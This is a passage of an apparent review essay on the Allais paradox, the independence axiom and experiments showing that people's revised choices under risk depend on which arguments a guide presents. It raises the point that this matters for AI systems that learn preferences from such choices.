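# How far guided reflection on the axioms of choice can be steered when an AI system gives the arguments and learns from the answers

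## The Allais choices, the independence axiom and guided revision

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each gamble, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from a few axioms about preference, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage did the same for situations where the probabilities are not given.

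People regularly break the axioms. Some change their choices when somebody points out the conflict, and decision theorists have often counted such changes in favour of the axioms. But whoever points out the conflict has to pick the argument, word it and decide when to stop. An AI system can do this in conversation, and may then use the new choices to work out what the person wants. How far those choices depend on the way the conversation went therefore matters in practice as well as in philosophy.

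### The two choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised the choices that produce the best-known violation of the independence axiom. He used sums of 100 million and 500 million francs; the usual version is in dollars.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | S: $1 million for sure | R: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
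| Problem 2 | S': 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | R': 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people take the sure million in Problem 1 because a chance at five million does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In Problem 2 the chances of winning look nearly equal, so the same people choose the bigger prize.

No expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer both of those options. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at zero, which is harmless because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. S beats R exactly when

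u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

In Problem 2, S' is worth 0.11u(1) and R' is worth 0.10u(5), so S' beats R' under the very same condition. Everything turns on whether u(5) is more or less than 1.1 times u(1). Someone who would get little more out of five million than out of one million should choose the safer option twice, and someone who would get twice as much out of it should choose the riskier option twice. The theory permits either. (At exactly 1.1 the person is indifferent in both problems.)

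That gives four patterns of response:

- SS': the safer option both times, consistent with expected utility.
- RR': the riskier option both times, also consistent.
- SR': safer in Problem 1 and riskier in Problem 2. This is the Allais pattern, and it violates expected utility.
- RS': riskier in Problem 1 and safer in Problem 2, the opposite violation.

Violations are common. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reviews five experimental studies published between 1968 and 1979 and puts the share of violations between 27% and 61%, with most results at or below 42%. Most people who violate the theory on Allais's problems choose SR'. Harman and Gonzalez (2015), in *Allais from Experience*, gave 100 online participants a version with prizes of 1,000 and 5,000. In Problem 1, 58% preferred the sure prize, but only 11% preferred the safer gamble in Problem 2.

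RS' may be rare partly because of the numbers Allais picked. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen (2024) studied a related family of problems. Participants chose between a sure $20 and one of 45 lotteries spread evenly over the possible gambles on $10, $20 and $30, then chose again after both options had been mixed with the same third lottery. Those who first took the sure $20 violated expected utility 15% of the time, while those who first took the lottery did so almost 40% of the time, by switching to the safer option. These are not Allais's own problems, so the result does not overturn the older counts, but it suggests that a general preference for certainty is a poor explanation of violations as a whole.

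### The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle

The axiom at stake is independence: if you prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion should not change your preference. In symbols, for any gambles p, q and r and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and λp + (1 − λ)r is the gamble that yields p with probability λ and r otherwise.

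The Allais pair fits this form. Let p be a sure $1 million, let q be a gamble with 10 chances in 11 of $5 million and 1 chance in 11 of nothing, and let λ be 0.11. The two mixtures are S and R if r is a sure $1 million, and S' and R' if r is nothing. A person who answers SR' prefers the mixture with p when the other 89% pays $1 million, and the mixture with q when it pays nothing. Under independence, what that 89% pays should make no difference to the choice.

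Mongin points out a gap in this derivation. It treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. A person who rejected that step but kept independence could make the same choices, so the choices alone don't show which of the two a person rejects. Most theorists still blame independence, partly because this makes the rival theories easier to build.

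Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom, stated in terms of events, is the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) starts from Savage's example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage formalizes the principle as his second postulate, P2. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event E, a person's preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are.

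P2 and the businessman's reasoning are not quite the same. According to Baccelli and Hartmann, Savage meant the sure-thing principle as a loose idea that motivates both P2 and a further postulate. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, argues that P2 is strictly stronger than what Savage first intended. Most decision theorists nevertheless now use the name "sure-thing principle" for P2. The difference between P2 and independence matters more. P2 applies to events, but Allais's problems contain only odds, so anyone who applies P2 to them must first invent the events. The reduction principle, on which a preference between uncertain acts should depend only on their probability distributions over outcomes, justifies this translation. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the whole dispute between Savage and Allais on that principle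 and on transitivity.

### Savage redraws the problem

In May 1952 the French national research centre, the CNRS, hosted a conference on risk in Paris. Savage presented his axioms there and Allais attacked expected utility. During a lunch break Allais put the two problems to Savage, who answered SR' and so violated his own postulate. Savage described the episode two years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) analyses his account step by step.

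Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and assigned the prizes to them as follows (his own sums were half as large):

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| S' | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| R' | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

He reasoned that if one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, his choice of gamble does not matter in either problem. So he looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where the two problems are identical, and asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift for 10 chances in 11 of five times as much. His taste was to keep the gift, so he concluded that he preferred S to R and S' to R', which changed his choices from SR' to SS'. SS' does not follow from the table alone, and a reader with more appetite for risk could follow every step and end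 at RR'.

Dietrich and colleagues also argue that Savage reasoned his way to a new preference for S' over R', but that reasoning could not remove his old preference for R' over S', which faded through an automatic process he observed but did not control. Savage admitted that he still felt the pull of his original answers. If a decision theorist led someone else through the same steps, that person might come to hold two contradictory preferences, and the older one might not fade, or might return when she looked at the percentages again. Savage had a special reason to trust the table, since he had built his theory on tables of that kind. Whether he corrected an error, as he believed, is a separate dispute. The table format by itself also makes the Allais pattern less common.

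The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen raised a different objection in 1972, which Mongin endorses. If the ten $5 million tickets of R' move from 2–11 to 91–100 while S, R and S' stay where they are, R' still carries a 10% chance of $5 million. But the two problems no longer reduce to the same comparison, because in Problem 2 the safer gamble now wins on tickets 1 to 11 and the riskier one wins on tickets 91 to 100. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious on this ground. That seems too strong, because if only the odds matter, Savage may use any layout with the right odds, including the convenient one. The objection does succeed against his table as an argument for people who care which prizes fall on the same ticket, and they have a reason to refuse the redrawing at the outset. It also shows that whoever draws the table chooses among many layouts with the same odds, a choice that is easy to miss.

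### Why Allais stood by the violation

Allais offered his problems as an argument that a rational person need not obey expected utility, not as a discovery about how ordinary people behave. Mongin went through the proceedings of the Paris conference and found that nearly everyone there already accepted that expected utility describes real behaviour badly. They disagreed about whether a rational person should obey it.

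His main reason was security. A very prudent person may put great weight on the guaranteed fortune in Problem 1 and choose more boldly in Problem 2, where both options will probably pay nothing. He also held that the chances within a gamble complement one another, so the value of eleven chances in a hundred of winning a million depends on whether the other 89 also bring a million or bring nothing. At the conference, the economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by asking what a person would prefer once part of the uncertainty had resolved. Allais answered that reasoning after the draw leaves out how the prospects combined before it.

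For Allais, rationality under risk required little more than ordering options consistently, using objective probabilities where they exist, and never taking a gamble with uniformly worse chances. These requirements do not imply the independence axiom. If his opponents rejected them, he proposed observing the choices of people generally considered rational, which he called an experimental definition of rationality. A weakness of this proposal is that he picked these people largely by reputation. He wrote in 2008, in a passage quoted by Jain and Nielsen, that every subject had shown a preference for security near certainty, but Jain and Nielsen's participants often showed the opposite preference.

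Despite their quarrel, Savage and Allais both appealed to considered judgement. Savage wrote that a person whose choices clash with a theory he has tentatively accepted must decide by reflection whether to give up the choices or the theory. Allais relied on the considered choices of prudent people. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has since turned the idea into a definition, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss: behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. These approaches all rely heavily on reflection, and they work only if the outcome does not depend on which analysis the person happens to see.

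### Constructed preferences and systems that learn them

Decision psychologists have a reason to doubt that condition. They think people often have no ready-made ranking of unfamiliar options and construct one when asked, from whatever the question makes prominent. Harman and Gonzalez presented the Allais gambles as text, as a ticket table, and as two unmarked buttons that participants pressed 100 times to learn what each paid. The majority reversal that appeared with text disappeared with the buttons, though individuals contradicted themselves about as often. Preferences are only partly constructed, however. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, 84% picked it from text and 94% from the table. The statistician Glenn Shafer extended the idea of construction to the theory itself. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argues that an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy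 with a gambler in a pure game of chance, and that other arguments are more cogent in some problems.

A preference learner infers what a person wants from her choices. A simple one might assume that she maximizes expected utility and estimate the ratio of u(5) to u(1), so that it could later choose investments for her. Choosing SS' implies a ratio below 1.1, and choosing RR' implies a ratio above it. No ratio fits SR', so this learner must treat one of the two answers as a mistake, with no evidence of which one. If she revises her choices to SS' or RR', the inconsistency disappears, but the estimate then depends on which pair she chose.

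### The loop, and what counts as procedure-dependence

Putting the learner together with somebody who supplies arguments gives a process with six steps.

1. The person makes a first choice in each problem, before any argument or prompt to reconsider. Suppose the result is SR'.
2. The guide, meaning whoever supplies the arguments and prompts (an experimenter, an adviser or an AI system), compares the choices with an axiom and detects a violation. A person who answered SS' passes this check and may never hear a counterargument.
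3. The guide presents an argument: Savage's table, say, or Allais's case for security, or simply the news that the two choices conflict.
4. The person makes a revised choice in the same problems. She may keep SR', change her answer to Problem 2 and arrive at SS', or change her answer to Problem 1 and arrive at RR'.
5. The preference learner updates its estimate of what she wants.
6. The guide selects the next argument or ends the exchange. Where one system is both guide and learner, the new estimate can influence the selection.

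Savage went through the first four steps more or less alone, with Allais supplying only the problems. The last two steps turn the sequence into a loop, in which the guide decides what to show next based on choices it helped to produce.

Procedure-dependence can arise at any point where the guide has discretion. Take a person with given first choices, and let π be a complete procedure for reflection: which arguments she sees, in what order and wording, and from whom. Write P(c | π) for the probability that her revised choices form pattern c. Now let π and π' be two procedures that differ only in features that are not themselves reasons for choosing one gamble over another. Her revised choice is procedure-dependent if, for some pattern c,

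P(c | π) ≠ P(c | π').

The order of two arguments is a feature of this kind, and so is the omission of one, because a guide's decision not to mention Allais's case for security is not itself a reason to choose differently. A correction to the stated odds does give the person a reason, so a change of mind in response to it does not count as procedure-dependence. The definition compares two ways of conducting the reflection, so it is not enough to show that she chose differently before and after an argument. Nobody can go through both procedures for the first time, so experimenters have to assign similar people to different procedures at random and compare the groups. Suppose most people who start at SR' finish at SS' after reading Savage and then Allais, and most finish at RR' after reading the same two texts in the opposite order. Their revised choices are then procedure-dependent, and a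 learner given only those choices will assign the two groups opposite tastes for risk.

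## How the argument people are shown changes what they settle on

Savage drew his own table and argued himself out of the Allais pattern. From the late 1960s, experimenters tested whether written arguments would lead other people to abandon it too. They recorded participants' first choices, gave them one or more texts to read, and let them choose again. The studies differ in which texts participants read, whether anything was at stake, and whether anyone talked to them before they chose again.

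### The early experiments

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the pioneering study, published in 1968, with business executives. They made their first choices and read arguments for and against several postulates of decision theory. MacCrimmon then discussed five of the postulates with them for about half an hour and offered them the chance to revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which reviews this literature and presents a new experiment, reports that most of the executives' choices agreed with the postulates either from the start or after the discussion.

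This apparent success for Savage is weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments were, because the total combines choices that never broke a postulate with choices that changed during the discussion. Later researchers also worried that the discussion itself had biased the executives towards the postulates. Half an hour with an expert who plainly knows the theory is a strong intervention. It is also the closest of these early designs to a conversation with an AI system, because the guide could respond to whatever the executives said.

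In Herbert Moskowitz's 1974 study, students faced Allais-type problems with their course grades at stake. They read one argument for the independence axiom and one against it, then chose again without a discussion like MacCrimmon's. Their choices moved only slightly towards expected utility. The discussion is an obvious possible reason for the gap between the two results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to it alone.

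In the same year, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published the best-known test. They gave 29 people the Allais problems with hypothetical prizes. Seventeen (59%) chose the Allais pattern, SR', and the other 12 took the safer option both times. Each person read a single argument against their choices and then chose again. Those who had answered SR' read Savage's case from a fictional "Dr. S", and the rest read Allais's case from a fictional "Dr. A".

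Most people in both groups kept their original answers. So at least 9 of the 17 violators still violated the axiom after reading Savage's argument, and at most 5 of the 12 compliers stopped complying after reading Allais's. The Allais pattern remained the most common response, and Allais's argument was slightly more persuasive than Savage's. With groups this small, a couple of people answering differently could have reversed that ranking. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose by choosing carefully.

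Slovic and Tversky also ran a second experiment, in which people read the arguments for both sides before choosing and rated how compelling they were. They rated the argument against independence higher, yet most chose in line with expected utility in the Allais problem. Benjamin and colleagues call the result puzzling. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found something similar in 1979 with a set of 20 rules, some drawn from decision theory and others from the reasons people commonly give for departing from it. Participants typically preferred the second kind, but their choices often contradicted their rankings. A guide who asks people which argument they find better may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who watches what they choose next.

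### The same test with 147 people

Almost 50 years later, economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with five times as many participants and real money. They ran it online in three stages during the COVID-19 lockdown.

1. Each participant made 30 choices between pairs of lotteries, in random order. Two of these choices formed an Allais-type pair. The other 28 came from earlier studies and served as a check that people behaved online much as they do in a laboratory.
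2. The software showed the participant the Allais-type pair again, together with her own answers and one written argument. Anyone who had violated the sure-thing principle, in either direction, read Savage's case for obeying it. Anyone who had complied read Allais's case for choosing SR'.
3. The participant made the same two choices again. The software then drew one of her 32 choices at random, and the university paid her whatever that lottery yielded. Payments averaged €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

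Participants saw the argument presented as the view of some economists. On the same screen, they read that there were no right or wrong answers and that they did not have to follow the economists' suggestion.

In the first round, 87 people (59%) complied by choosing SS' or RR'. The 60 violations were split fairly evenly between SR' and RS', so there was no systematic Allais pattern. The display may have contributed to this. Like Savage's table, it showed each lottery as 100 numbered tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose.

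The second round went as follows.

| | Complied in the second round | Violated in the second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied at first, then read Allais's argument | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Violated at first, then read Savage's argument | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

Of the 147 participants, 65 (44%) switched sides, but the number who complied only fell from 87 to 86 because the switches in each direction happened to nearly cancel out. The stable total therefore doesn't show that the arguments had no effect.

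The two arguments changed which kind of violation people committed. Afterwards, 50 people chose SR' and 11 chose RS', an imbalance far too large for chance. Of those 50, 31 had complied in the first round and moved to SR' after reading Allais's argument, 17 had chosen SR' both times, and two had started at RS'. Savage's argument drew 16 people away from RS', which neither argument defended. A systematic Allais pattern therefore appeared that had been absent before, partly because Allais's argument recommended it and partly because Savage's reduced the opposite violation. The Osnabrück team acknowledged that giving people a case for SR' and none for RS' could favour this outcome.

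The experiment used a single pair of problems, and other prizes or odds might give different results. The prizes were also small, whereas Allais's argument for security was about a guaranteed fortune, so it may have been less persuasive here. A parallel Osnabrück experiment on choices over time gave similar results. It tested the rule that delaying two rewards by the same amount of time should not change which one a person prefers.

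### Which argument persuaded more people

The team's evidence does not support its conclusion that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's. Thirty-one people moved from compliance to SR' and only 16 moved from SR' to compliance (p = 0.029), but these counts come from groups of very different sizes. Eighty-seven people read Allais's argument, and 36% of them moved to SR'. Only 33 to 42 people started at SR' and read Savage's argument. Of these, 16 moved to compliance, 17 stayed, and up to nine others may have switched to RS', so between 38% and 48% moved to compliance.

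If the RS' group is included, Savage's argument looks even stronger. After reading it, 32 of 60 violators (53%) switched to compliance, while 31 of 87 compliers (36%) switched to the pattern Allais's argument defended after reading that argument. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it is a poor measure of which argument is better, because participants read an argument chosen according to their first answers rather than at random. People who violated the principle may have been less sure of their answers or may have slipped on one of the two problems. Either would have made them more likely to change their answers, whichever argument they read.

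### From 37% to 81%

The Osnabrück design was even-handed in that everybody read an argument against their own position. A guide could instead argue with only one group. If it gave Savage's argument to the violators and left the compliers alone, the 87 compliers would stay and 32 violators would join them, for a total of 119 of 147, or 81%. If it gave Allais's argument only to the compliers, 54 of the 147 would still comply, or 37%.

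By the same calculation, 19 people (13%) would finish at the Allais pattern, SR', if they saw only Savage's argument, and at least 64 (44%) would if they saw only Allais's. The people and their first choices are the same in both cases, and neither guide tells them anything false. A guide who repeated an argument, or discussed it for half an hour as MacCrimmon did, might push people further.

Both figures assume, however, that people who read no argument would repeat their first choices. The Osnabrück experiment had no group that chose again without an argument, so it cannot show whether that is true. Let c be the share of compliers who would drift into violation if simply asked again, and v the share of violators who would drift into compliance. The number in compliance is then

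87(1 − c) + 32 if the guide uses only Savage's argument,

54 + 60v if the guide uses only Allais's argument.

The two percentages above set c and v at zero. The larger these rates really are, the closer together the two outcomes come.

The experiment by Benjamin and colleagues comes closest to providing a baseline. They asked Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their own answers and let them keep both, change one or change both. About half of the pairs were already consistent, and the researchers included these partly to find out how often people change an answer just because they are invited to. The 237 students who attended two sessions made changes to 1.9% of the consistent pairs and 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. If c and v were both 1.9%, the two outcomes would be 80% and 38%, almost the same as before.

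That rate is probably too low for the purpose, because the students were looking at two answers that already agreed and could leave them unchanged. Someone who has to choose again between two lotteries she finds about equally attractive may well answer differently the second time. In an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues also describe, people made 25 risky choices twice in a row and could then revise some of them. Their revisions made the two sets of answers more alike, so the sets must have differed at first. The Osnabrück participants fall between these two cases, since they saw their earlier answers on the screen but had to make the choices again.

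The number of compliers who switched to violation doesn't by itself show that Allais's argument had any effect, because random reversal could produce the same number. Suppose each answer had a one-in-four chance of changing on a second asking, independently of the other. A complier switches to violation when exactly one of her two answers changes, which would happen with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. About 33 of the 87 compliers would then switch, which is the number who actually did.

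The direction of the changes is much better evidence. If answers to the two problems are equally likely to change, random reversals should move as many compliers to RS' as to SR', but 31 moved to SR' and two to RS'. If those two changed by chance, and another two of the 31 did as well, c is about 4 in 87. This may be an underestimate, because Allais's argument could have persuaded some people who would otherwise have switched to RS' at random. Still, a high rate of random reversal is hard to reconcile with a split of 31 to two.

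There is no similar check for the violators. Someone who chose inconsistently by mistake could correct the choice on a second look without Savage's argument. In the studies that Benjamin and colleagues review, people face the same problems over several rounds without being given arguments, and their choices generally fit expected utility better in later rounds. The effect is weaker when people can only think again and never see how the gambles turn out, as in Osnabrück. In the extreme case, all 32 violators who moved into compliance would have done so without Savage's argument.

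| Assumption about people who read no argument | Only Savage's argument | Only Allais's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 81% | 37% |
| 1.9% of each group change | 80% | 38% |
| 4 of 87 compliers and 32 of 60 violators change | 78% | 59% |

The upper figure is fairly reliable, but the lower one is much less certain. Even in the last row, the two guides differ by about 19 percentage points, and that gap comes from whether people are shown Allais's argument. A proper test would need a third group that saw its earlier answers and chose again without reading any arguments.

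### One argument or both

A participant who reads an argument against a choice she has just made may guess that the experimenter wants her to change it. If she changes it for that reason, which is called a demand effect, her new choice is little evidence of what she thinks of the lotteries. The Osnabrück team offered the unequal switching rates, 53% and 36%, as evidence against a demand effect, reasoning that people who merely obeyed would switch equally often whichever argument they read. This evidence is weak, since violators could be more obliging than compliers, or one text could sound more authoritative than the other.

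Kruse, a member of the team, had made a more direct comparison in a 2022 doctoral thesis. In one treatment, participants read a single argument against their first choices, as in the larger experiment. In the other, they read both arguments, whatever they had chosen. If people switched because they inferred from a single argument what the experimenter wanted, adding the opposite argument should have made the experimenter's wishes less clear and reduced switching. Kruse found that the decision to switch did not depend on the treatment.

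This result is evidence against the idea that people simply follow whichever single text they receive. They may still have been responding to the invitation to think again, because both treatments included that invitation and both showed participants an argument against their own choices. A participant who believed that the experimenter hoped for some change, in any direction, would have had the same reason to switch in either treatment. Also, finding no difference between two groups does not establish that there is none, particularly if the groups are small.

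Kruse's result suggests that showing people both arguments may not protect them from a guide's influence. Participants who also read the case for their original choices gave them up about as readily as those who did not. If the Osnabrück sample behaved the same way, giving everybody both texts would leave compliance close to the 59% seen when each person got the opposing text. It would avoid the 81% and the 37%, which arise when one group gets a counterargument and the other gets nothing. But many people would still settle on choices different from their first ones.

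### Whether people who kept their choices understood the argument

The Osnabrück team concluded from the persistence of the Allais pattern that Allais was right and that violating the sure-thing principle can be reasonable. The best support for this comes from the 17 people who chose SR', read the case against it and chose SR' again with money at stake. They are a minority, about a third as many as the 54 who kept complying with the principle after reading Allais. Some of the 17 may also have repeated their choice because they did not follow Savage's reasoning, and the revised choices don't show who misunderstood the argument and who understood but rejected it.

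Experimenters can reduce that ambiguity by explaining more, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that the harder a researcher works to explain an axiom, the more clearly participants can see what the researcher hopes they will do. MacCrimmon's half-hour discussion probably produced both better understanding and more pressure than a paragraph on a screen would.

A 2017 experiment by Eli trained participants in three rules: the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's own argument, and a third rule that breaks independence in the opposite direction. Eli tested whether they understood the rules and gave them an incentive to learn. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose the Allais pattern. Misunderstanding is therefore probably not the only reason people keep to that pattern. However, the largest group may not have been a majority, and training in a rule based on Allais's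 argument may itself have made the pattern more attractive. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used a different method and got a result more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and only later showed them where they had broken those rules.

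## What people do when shown that their choices break a rule they accepted

A guide can prompt a person to reconsider without giving any argument, by showing her that two of her own choices conflict. She then has no expert's opinion to agree with, and she can resolve the conflict by changing either choice. But the guide still decides which rule makes the choices conflict, and she may never have accepted that rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, dealt with this by having people choose their rules before they saw any lotteries. They count a person's original lottery choices as a mistake by her own standards if she broke a rule she had chosen and changed those choices once she saw this.

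### Rules first, lotteries second

Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three blocks.

1. **Rules.** Participants saw 18 rules, drawn as pictures in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence. Another six were control axioms, each the opposite of a standard axiom and deliberately unappealing. The last six were meaningless, and served to make the pairing harder to notice.
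2. **Lotteries.** Participants answered 33 questions about lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted the questions from studies in which people had often broken the axioms.
3. **Reconciliation.** Whenever a participant's lottery choices broke a rule she had accepted, she saw the rule and the choices on one screen, with a neutral explanation of how they differed. She could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone.

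Accepting a rule affected what people earned. Suppose the computer drew the independence axiom for payment at the end of the session. The participant first chose between two new lotteries, p and q. The next choice was between a mixture of p with a third lottery and the same mixture of q. If she had accepted independence and chosen p, the computer chose the mixture with p for her and paid her whatever it yielded. If she had not accepted independence, she chose the mixture herself. Anyone who could imagine wanting the other mixture had a reason to reject the rule. The computer did not reveal which rule it was applying, because a participant who knew she was facing a control axiom could have chosen the lottery she liked less and still got the mixture she wanted.

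People might accept rules to save themselves a decision, or because a rule on an experimenter's screen looks official. The control axioms measure that tendency. The control for independence requires someone who picks p over q to pick the mixture with q over the mixture with p. Participants considered each axiom and its control separately, so they could accept both or neither. 83% of participants accepted independence, and 14% accepted its control. Across all six pairs, the average acceptance rate was about 85% for the axioms and 10% for the controls.

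Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. In the second block, people had three chances to break independence, and 75% of those who had accepted it broke it at least once. Across the six axioms, people broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time (p = 0.131).

### How people settled the conflicts

| Rule, in the laboratory | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
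|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |

Across the six axioms, people who resolved a conflict usually changed their choices to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck read this as evidence that many violations are mistakes. Support for independence was weaker than average, and people most often left conflicts with it unresolved.

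One of the three independence problems closely resembles Allais's. Participants chose between $10 for sure and an 80% chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Thirty-seven people who had accepted the independence axiom broke it in these choices. Twenty-one of them left the conflict unresolved, 11 changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, four dropped the axiom, and one made some other change.

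Those 21 people are weak evidence for Allais's view. They kept their choices after seeing the rule, the choices and an explanation of the conflict, but they also kept the rule. Participants also left many conflicts with stochastic dominance unresolved. That axiom forbids taking a lottery when another offers a better chance of beating any given sum. Allais himself insisted on it, and it was the most popular rule in the first block, with 90% acceptance. Yet participants left 49% of their dominance conflicts unresolved, slightly more than for independence. Few of them can have had a principled reason, so leaving an independence conflict unresolved is poor evidence of a principled reason too. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three axioms with the fewest revisions all involve mixing outcomes or lotteries, which may make the conflict harder to see.

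People may also break the rule because they misunderstand the lotteries. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this in experiments with more than 4,000 people, using violations of the same kind as the $10 and $13.50 problem. Their checks of whether people understood the options did not indicate that error caused these violations. But the same checks missed many plainly wrong choices in similar tasks without risk, so they cannot rule error out. Two broader methods gave conflicting results. Comparing risky choices with the riskless tasks pointed to error as the cause of the violations, while using people's confidence in their choices pointed to error as the cause of the *absence* of violations.

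Fatigue probably explains some of the inaction. Participants faced six conflicts on average, and some faced as many as 22. They left 31% unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last (p = 0.148). In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last (p < 0.001). A conflict's place in the order is no reason to resolve it or leave it, but a guide who raises a dozen conflicts in one sitting could get different revised choices by changing the order, without giving any arguments.

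### When people accept the opposite rule

The control axioms also test the reconciliation stage. Across all the axioms in the laboratory, participants who resolved a conflict with a standard axiom sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the control axioms (p < 0.0001). If people changed their lotteries merely because a screen had reported a conflict, they should have done so as readily for a bad rule as for a good one.

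The people who accept a bad rule might differ from everyone else, so Nielsen and Rehbeck separately analyzed those who had accepted both a standard axiom and its opposite, the control axiom. These people changed their lottery choices in 40% of conflicts with the standard axioms and dropped the axiom in 23%. For the control axioms, the figures were 19% and 43%. When they saw the two opposed rules together and dropped just one, they dropped the control axiom 89% of the time. This is good evidence that people distinguish between rules and do not simply obey them, although 36% is a high rate of obedience to rules designed to have no appeal.

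That evidence combines results for six axioms, however, and the contrast is much weaker for independence alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 college-educated Americans, focusing on independence and its opposite.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
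| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory data, the difference is in the expected direction, but with only 29 conflicts in the control it is not statistically significant (p = 0.139). Online, there is almost no difference (p = 0.788).

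Online participants changed their lotteries to fit the opposite rule in 31% of 216 conflicts. Any pair of choices that breaks the opposite rule satisfies independence, so these changes turned about 67 pairs that agreed with expected utility theory into violations. A guide who checked only for breaches of independence would have left those pairs alone.

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that noise made the two rows look alike, because online participants pay less attention and independence is the hardest of their axioms to grasp. People who did worse on questions about the instructions were indeed more likely to accept the opposite rule. So considered agreement may explain the 31% for independence, and confusion the 31% for the opposite rule. But the opposite rule was included as a control, to measure how often people go along with a rule that has nothing to recommend it, and online they went along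 with it as often as with independence. The 31% for independence is therefore not evidence that people saw the axiom's merits when they looked at their own choices.

The online results favour independence at the earlier stage, where 75% of participants accepted it and 25% accepted its opposite. As a result, participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in roughly 146 conflicts, against 67 for the opposite rule. This difference comes entirely from the first two blocks, which determined how many conflicts of each kind there were, and not from how people responded once they saw a conflict.

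### Who sided with the axiom, and how fast

Online participants also took a ten-question cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%.

People who changed their lotteries made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom and 27 for people who left the conflict standing. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that quick responses often indicate strong preferences, so people who changed their lotteries may really have wanted to follow the axiom, while people who dropped it may have been nearly indifferent or confused. They also suggest that some people may have used the rule to settle choices they found difficult. One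 participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the most troubling, and that they had switched them all to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that these are only correlations.

Deference to the rule would produce much the same pattern. Someone who lets the rule decide can answer quickly, while dropping a rule she accepted earlier may take more thought. The more reflective participants sided with independence less often than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if careful reflection led people to it, as Savage believed. But test scores did not predict how people handled conflicts with the opposite rule, so low scorers cannot simply be people who follow any rule put to them.

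### Splitting independence into simpler parts

In the Cornell experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, 596 students made hypothetical choices about retirement without ever being shown a rule. They answered 37 questions based on a single decision tree. In the tree, an investor picks a safe or a risky portfolio at 35, and at 50, after the risky one has risen or fallen, she decides whether to take a further risk. The students saw parts of this tree in seven formats, including a single decision by itself, a complete plan made in advance, and a pair of lotteries with the tree removed.

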